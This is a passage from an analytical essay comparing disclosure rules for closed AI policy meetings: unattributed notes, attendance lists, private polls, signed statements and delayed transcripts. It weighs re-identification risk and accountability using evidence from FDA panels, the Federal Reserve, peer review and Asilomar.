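These odds assume that all three testers were equally likely to make the remark. Usually they are not. If $w_i$ is how likely the outsider thinks person $i$ was to say it, relative to the others who fit, the chance that it was person $i$ is:

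$$P(i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The sum covers everyone who fits. Suppose one of the three has already complained in public about weak testing, and the outsider thinks she is four times as likely to have made the remark as either of the others. The chance that she made it is then 4/(4 + 1 + 1), or two in three. The outsider would have reason to suspect her even if one of the others had made the remark.

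Managers at the speaker's company can narrow down who spoke even further, because they know what its tests found. If the three testers work for different companies and only one company's tests missed such an ability, that company's managers can identify her immediately. Non-attribution therefore protects her less from her employer than from strangers.

The organizer could make the remark vaguer by writing only that tests sometimes miss dangerous abilities. If six attendees from government safety institutes also ran tests, nine people could have made it instead of three. But readers would no longer know that the speaker had seen this happen inside a company, which was the main reason to take the remark seriously.

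Toner and colleagues' report on a closed workshop in July 2025 shows how such details accumulate. It names 14 authors and lists six other participants in its acknowledgments. It describes an unnamed employee of a leading AI company who used internal AI tools to create about a thousand training environments for future models. Knowing that the speaker worked at such a company makes the claim more convincing but narrows the list of people who could have made it. This anecdote is harmless, and the speaker may well have approved it, but the same details attached to a criticism of the company could expose the critic.

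Lists of names make it easier to guess who said what. The contributors to the 2026 Singapore report included two people from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. If a participant later repeated what "someone from OpenAI" had said, a reader with the list would probably know who it was. Chatham House advises against circulating the list of participants beyond the meeting and against identifying a speaker, even implicitly.

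### Comparing the disclosure rules

An organizer can combine several rules, but each protects a speaker from different people.

| Rule | What outsiders learn | Does it hide her view from an employer or funder in the room? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattributed notes | Arguments without names | No | Nobody answers for a claim |
| Published attendance list | Who came | No | Outsiders can guess who said what |
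| Private poll before discussion | The totals, if published | Yes, unless the answers are unanimous | No reasons |
| Signed final statement | What the signatories agreed on | No | Disagreement disappears |
| Delayed release of a named record | Everything, years later | No | Newer speakers may hold back anyway |

The support for *unattributed notes* is mainly theoretical. In the earlier example of two advisers, leaving out the names removed most of the reward for conforming. The closest real evidence is the Elsevier pilot, in which reviewers were much more willing to have their words published than their names. Like people at AI meetings, reviewers judge work in which others have a stake. But they write alone, and their fields are often large enough to keep them anonymous. Few people run safety tests at leading AI companies, so it is easier to guess who made a comment.

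The drawback is that readers can't judge a claim by who made it. Toner and colleagues write that private conversations, including some at their workshop, confirmed that AI company staff use AI heavily in their research and that this was not just marketing. Readers have to take their word for it. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) published recommendations from a group of "international experts" whom it may not name without their permission. One was for researchers to focus on the additional risk that open-source AI creates. That may be good advice, but readers can't check whether any of the experts stood to gain from it. Concordia AI (2024) summarized a Singapore workshop under the same Rule and warned that participants did not necessarily endorse the whole summary, so readers can't tell which participants endorsed any given sentence.

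Speakers may also prepare less if nobody will attribute their remarks to them. Newcomers at the Fed cited more figures after they learned that transcripts would be published, although part of that rise may predate the change.

Some organizers ask speakers for permission before quoting them. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) covers three days of discussions under the Chatham House Rule, including a panel of national security experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Fathom published only quotes participants explicitly agreed to share. This lets a speaker check whether the wording would identify her. It may also make the published remarks blander or more flattering than the discussion, since Elsevier's reviewers were much more likely to sign a favorable review than a critical one.

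No study in this field isolates the effect of publishing an attendance list. The closest result is from the BMJ, where more reviewers declined if they had to reveal their names to authors, but signing a criticism exposes someone much more than attending a workshop does. The best argument for a list is the FDA's reason for rejecting secret ballots, which is that the public should be able to connect experts with their opinions and check for conflicts of interest. An attendance list shows who had access, though not who said what.

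Some closed meetings publish a list of participants. For example, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) named attendees of a closed-door event in New Delhi. Guest and colleagues suggest naming only participants for whom the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and saying publicly that the list is partial. This protects nervous attendees from casual readers, but people who know the field can often guess who is missing. In its account of who attended, The Future Society gave the number of experts and countries, the kinds of organization the experts came from, and the names of two multilateral bodies, the OECD and UNESCO. This reveals less about individuals, but also less about whose interests were represented.

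A *private poll before discussion* is the only rule in the table that can hide a view from an employer who attends. It is based on Deutsch and Gerard's laboratory finding that people conform less if they have already written down their own answer. The FDA's panels also became less unanimous when members began voting simultaneously. Those panels are fairly similar to an AI risk meeting, because in both, experts with commercial ties judge a risk on incomplete evidence. However, the panels vote after discussion, not before.

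A poll might ask all 30 people at the imagined workshop whether developers should release their strongest models. If 12 say no, nobody can tell who they are. But if the organizer then reports the developers' eight employees separately and all eight said no, readers will know how each of them answered. With published totals, readers would know how many people had been asked, which they could not learn from Axios's "many employees," but they still would not know how representative the attendees were.

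Polls don't collect reasons, so organizers can also ask for unsigned written arguments, which would reduce the influence of status. At the AI conference that Rastogi and colleagues studied, senior reviewers had less influence on decisions when reviewers couldn't see one another's names. An employer may still recognize an employee's argument, so written comments offer less protection than a vote.

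A signed final statement lets people debate in private and then answer publicly for their conclusions, much as the delegates of 1787 did. The BMJ's experiments suggest that signing doesn't have to lower the quality of what people write, but scientists who sign an IDAIS statement are in a different position because they have to agree on one text with colleagues who are watching.

Visser and Swank's model predicts that committees like this will try to look united. A consensus statement contains only what everyone was prepared to accept, and readers usually can't see who declined to sign or what the group left out. But the signatories' names make it more influential. Guest and colleagues hope that a joint statement will show each government that the other country's experts are also worried, and they concede that it will attract less attention if the participants are secret.

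Signed statements don't have to hide disagreement. Participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop disagreed sharply about how fast AI would progress. Some later published a joint article, under their own names, on points the two camps agreed on. The camps' differences were already on record elsewhere, so readers could tell how significant the agreement was.

*Delayed release* of a named record has the most direct evidence, because the FOMC tried it. Its members kept giving reasons for their views, and Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that their advice improved. But newcomers asked far fewer questions relative to veterans, even though the transcripts would stay private for five years. AI company staff have less job security than Fed governors, and many will still be building careers in the same small industry in five years, so they might hold back more.

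Delay would also make the record less useful, because policymakers who want to know what AI companies are seeing inside their laboratories can't wait until 2031. A delayed record would mostly help hold speakers accountable, especially for their forecasts. By 2030, readers of a transcript of the July 2025 workshop could see who had correctly predicted the pace of AI research, which would give forecasters a reason to be careful. Prat's theory also favors publishing advice once its consequences are visible.

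Warnings of catastrophe are harder to judge in this way. If a warning that a model could escape human control leads people to prevent the escape, the warning may later look like a false alarm. Warsh opposed transcripts of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee for this reason. An organizer could adopt the Bank's two-day rule and keep a named record of prepared presentations but not of open discussion. The Athens Roundtable divided its day similarly, with plenary sessions in the morning and closed dialogues in the afternoon.

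### The case against closed meetings, and the organizers' reply

The objection to closed AI meetings is strongest when the participants shape rules that will bind other people. In August 2026, White House officials met representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss how the government might review the strongest models before their launch. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026), the details were not going to be made public. The companies had a chance to influence a framework that would apply to them and their competitors, and neither those competitors nor the public could see what they asked for.

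Even a meeting that decides nothing gives its guests an advantage. People at Toner and colleagues' workshop heard in July 2025 how AI companies were using their own models, while outsiders had to wait for the report in January 2026. Under the Chatham House Rule, guests may immediately use what they learn. Organizers choose the guests, so they also choose who gets the advantage. An outsider who thinks a claim is wrong can't correct it until the report appears, and even then can't ask the speaker to defend it.

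The evidence for secrecy is also thinner than organizers tend to assume. FDA panelists explain their votes publicly and by name on questions with large financial stakes for companies, and they still disagree. Members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee and the executive board of Sweden's Riksbank dissent by name while in office. Harden and Kirkland found almost no loss of compromise in American states that opened their legislative meetings to the public. Organizers who adopt non-attribution rules should have to explain why AI experts can't speak on the record when experts on drugs and interest rates do.

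A closed meeting may also make it easier for insiders to stay silent elsewhere. An employee who has confided her doubts to 30 well-connected people might feel that she has done her duty, even if none of them acts. Nobody has measured whether this happens, and the interviews with Axios show that some employees have taken their doubts further. But if a warning stays private, legislators can't question the person who gave it.

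Finally, secrecy can make good conclusions look suspect. In 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, the main organizer, invited journalists and later said that their presence kept people from seeing the conference as "a secretive meeting of scientists" whose conclusions everybody else had to accept. Guest and colleagues, who recount this, add that the US National Institutes of Health adopted recommendations from the conference's summary statement. Berg was judging his own success, as Madison was when he defended secrecy, but Asilomar at least shows that scientists can discuss the dangers of their own work in front of reporters.

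Guest and colleagues defend non-attribution for unofficial dialogues that include Chinese and American experts. They think it lets participants speak more freely and can keep a good proposal from becoming controversial because of who suggested it. Hiding some participants' attendance may also lower the political risk enough for them to come. If so, a meeting without that protection would often lack the people organizers most need to hear from. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, also describes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts as essential forums for candid discussion.

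This reply is somewhat persuasive, because FDA panelists are mostly outsiders to the companies they judge, while AI organizers often want to hear from employees who would say little or nothing at a public hearing. The BMJ's higher refusal rate is modest evidence that attribution can lead some experts to decline, and studies of people who attend will always miss this effect. But organizers also have an interest in the arrangement. Fynn Heide, one of the guide's three authors, went on to run the Safe AI Forum, which organizes IDAIS.

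Guest and colleagues accept that confidentiality may reduce accountability "in significant and harmful ways". They judge it worthwhile for the dialogues they discuss, but say it may do more harm than good in other settings, such as meetings between governments. By that reasoning, candor alone is a weak justification for private talks between a government and the companies it may regulate, though confidentiality might still be needed to protect commercial secrets or details of security flaws.

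Unofficial dialogues can also become influential enough to need more scrutiny. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI quotes Ya-Qin Zhang, one of IDAIS's founders, as saying that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a credible reference when making policy. Zhang has reason to emphasize their influence, but if he is right, the public has a stronger claim to know how the participants reached their conclusions and who disagreed.

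An organizer can disclose who paid for a meeting, how it chose the participants and which organizations they came from without attributing any remarks, so the case for hiding who said what doesn't justify withholding these details. Fathom, for instance, states that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no money from corporations, including AI developers.

The candor argument also came up at Toner and colleagues' workshop, applied to regulation. Some attendees with government experience praised AI companies' willingness to share information informally with government agencies. Toner and colleagues caution that strict disclosure laws could make companies more guarded by giving their lawyers more say over what they share. Greenspan made much the same prediction about the Fed in 1993, and he made it under his own name, so members of Congress could weigh his interest in the matter and question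 him about it. Readers of the workshop report can't tell whether the attendees who praised the companies had ever worked for one.
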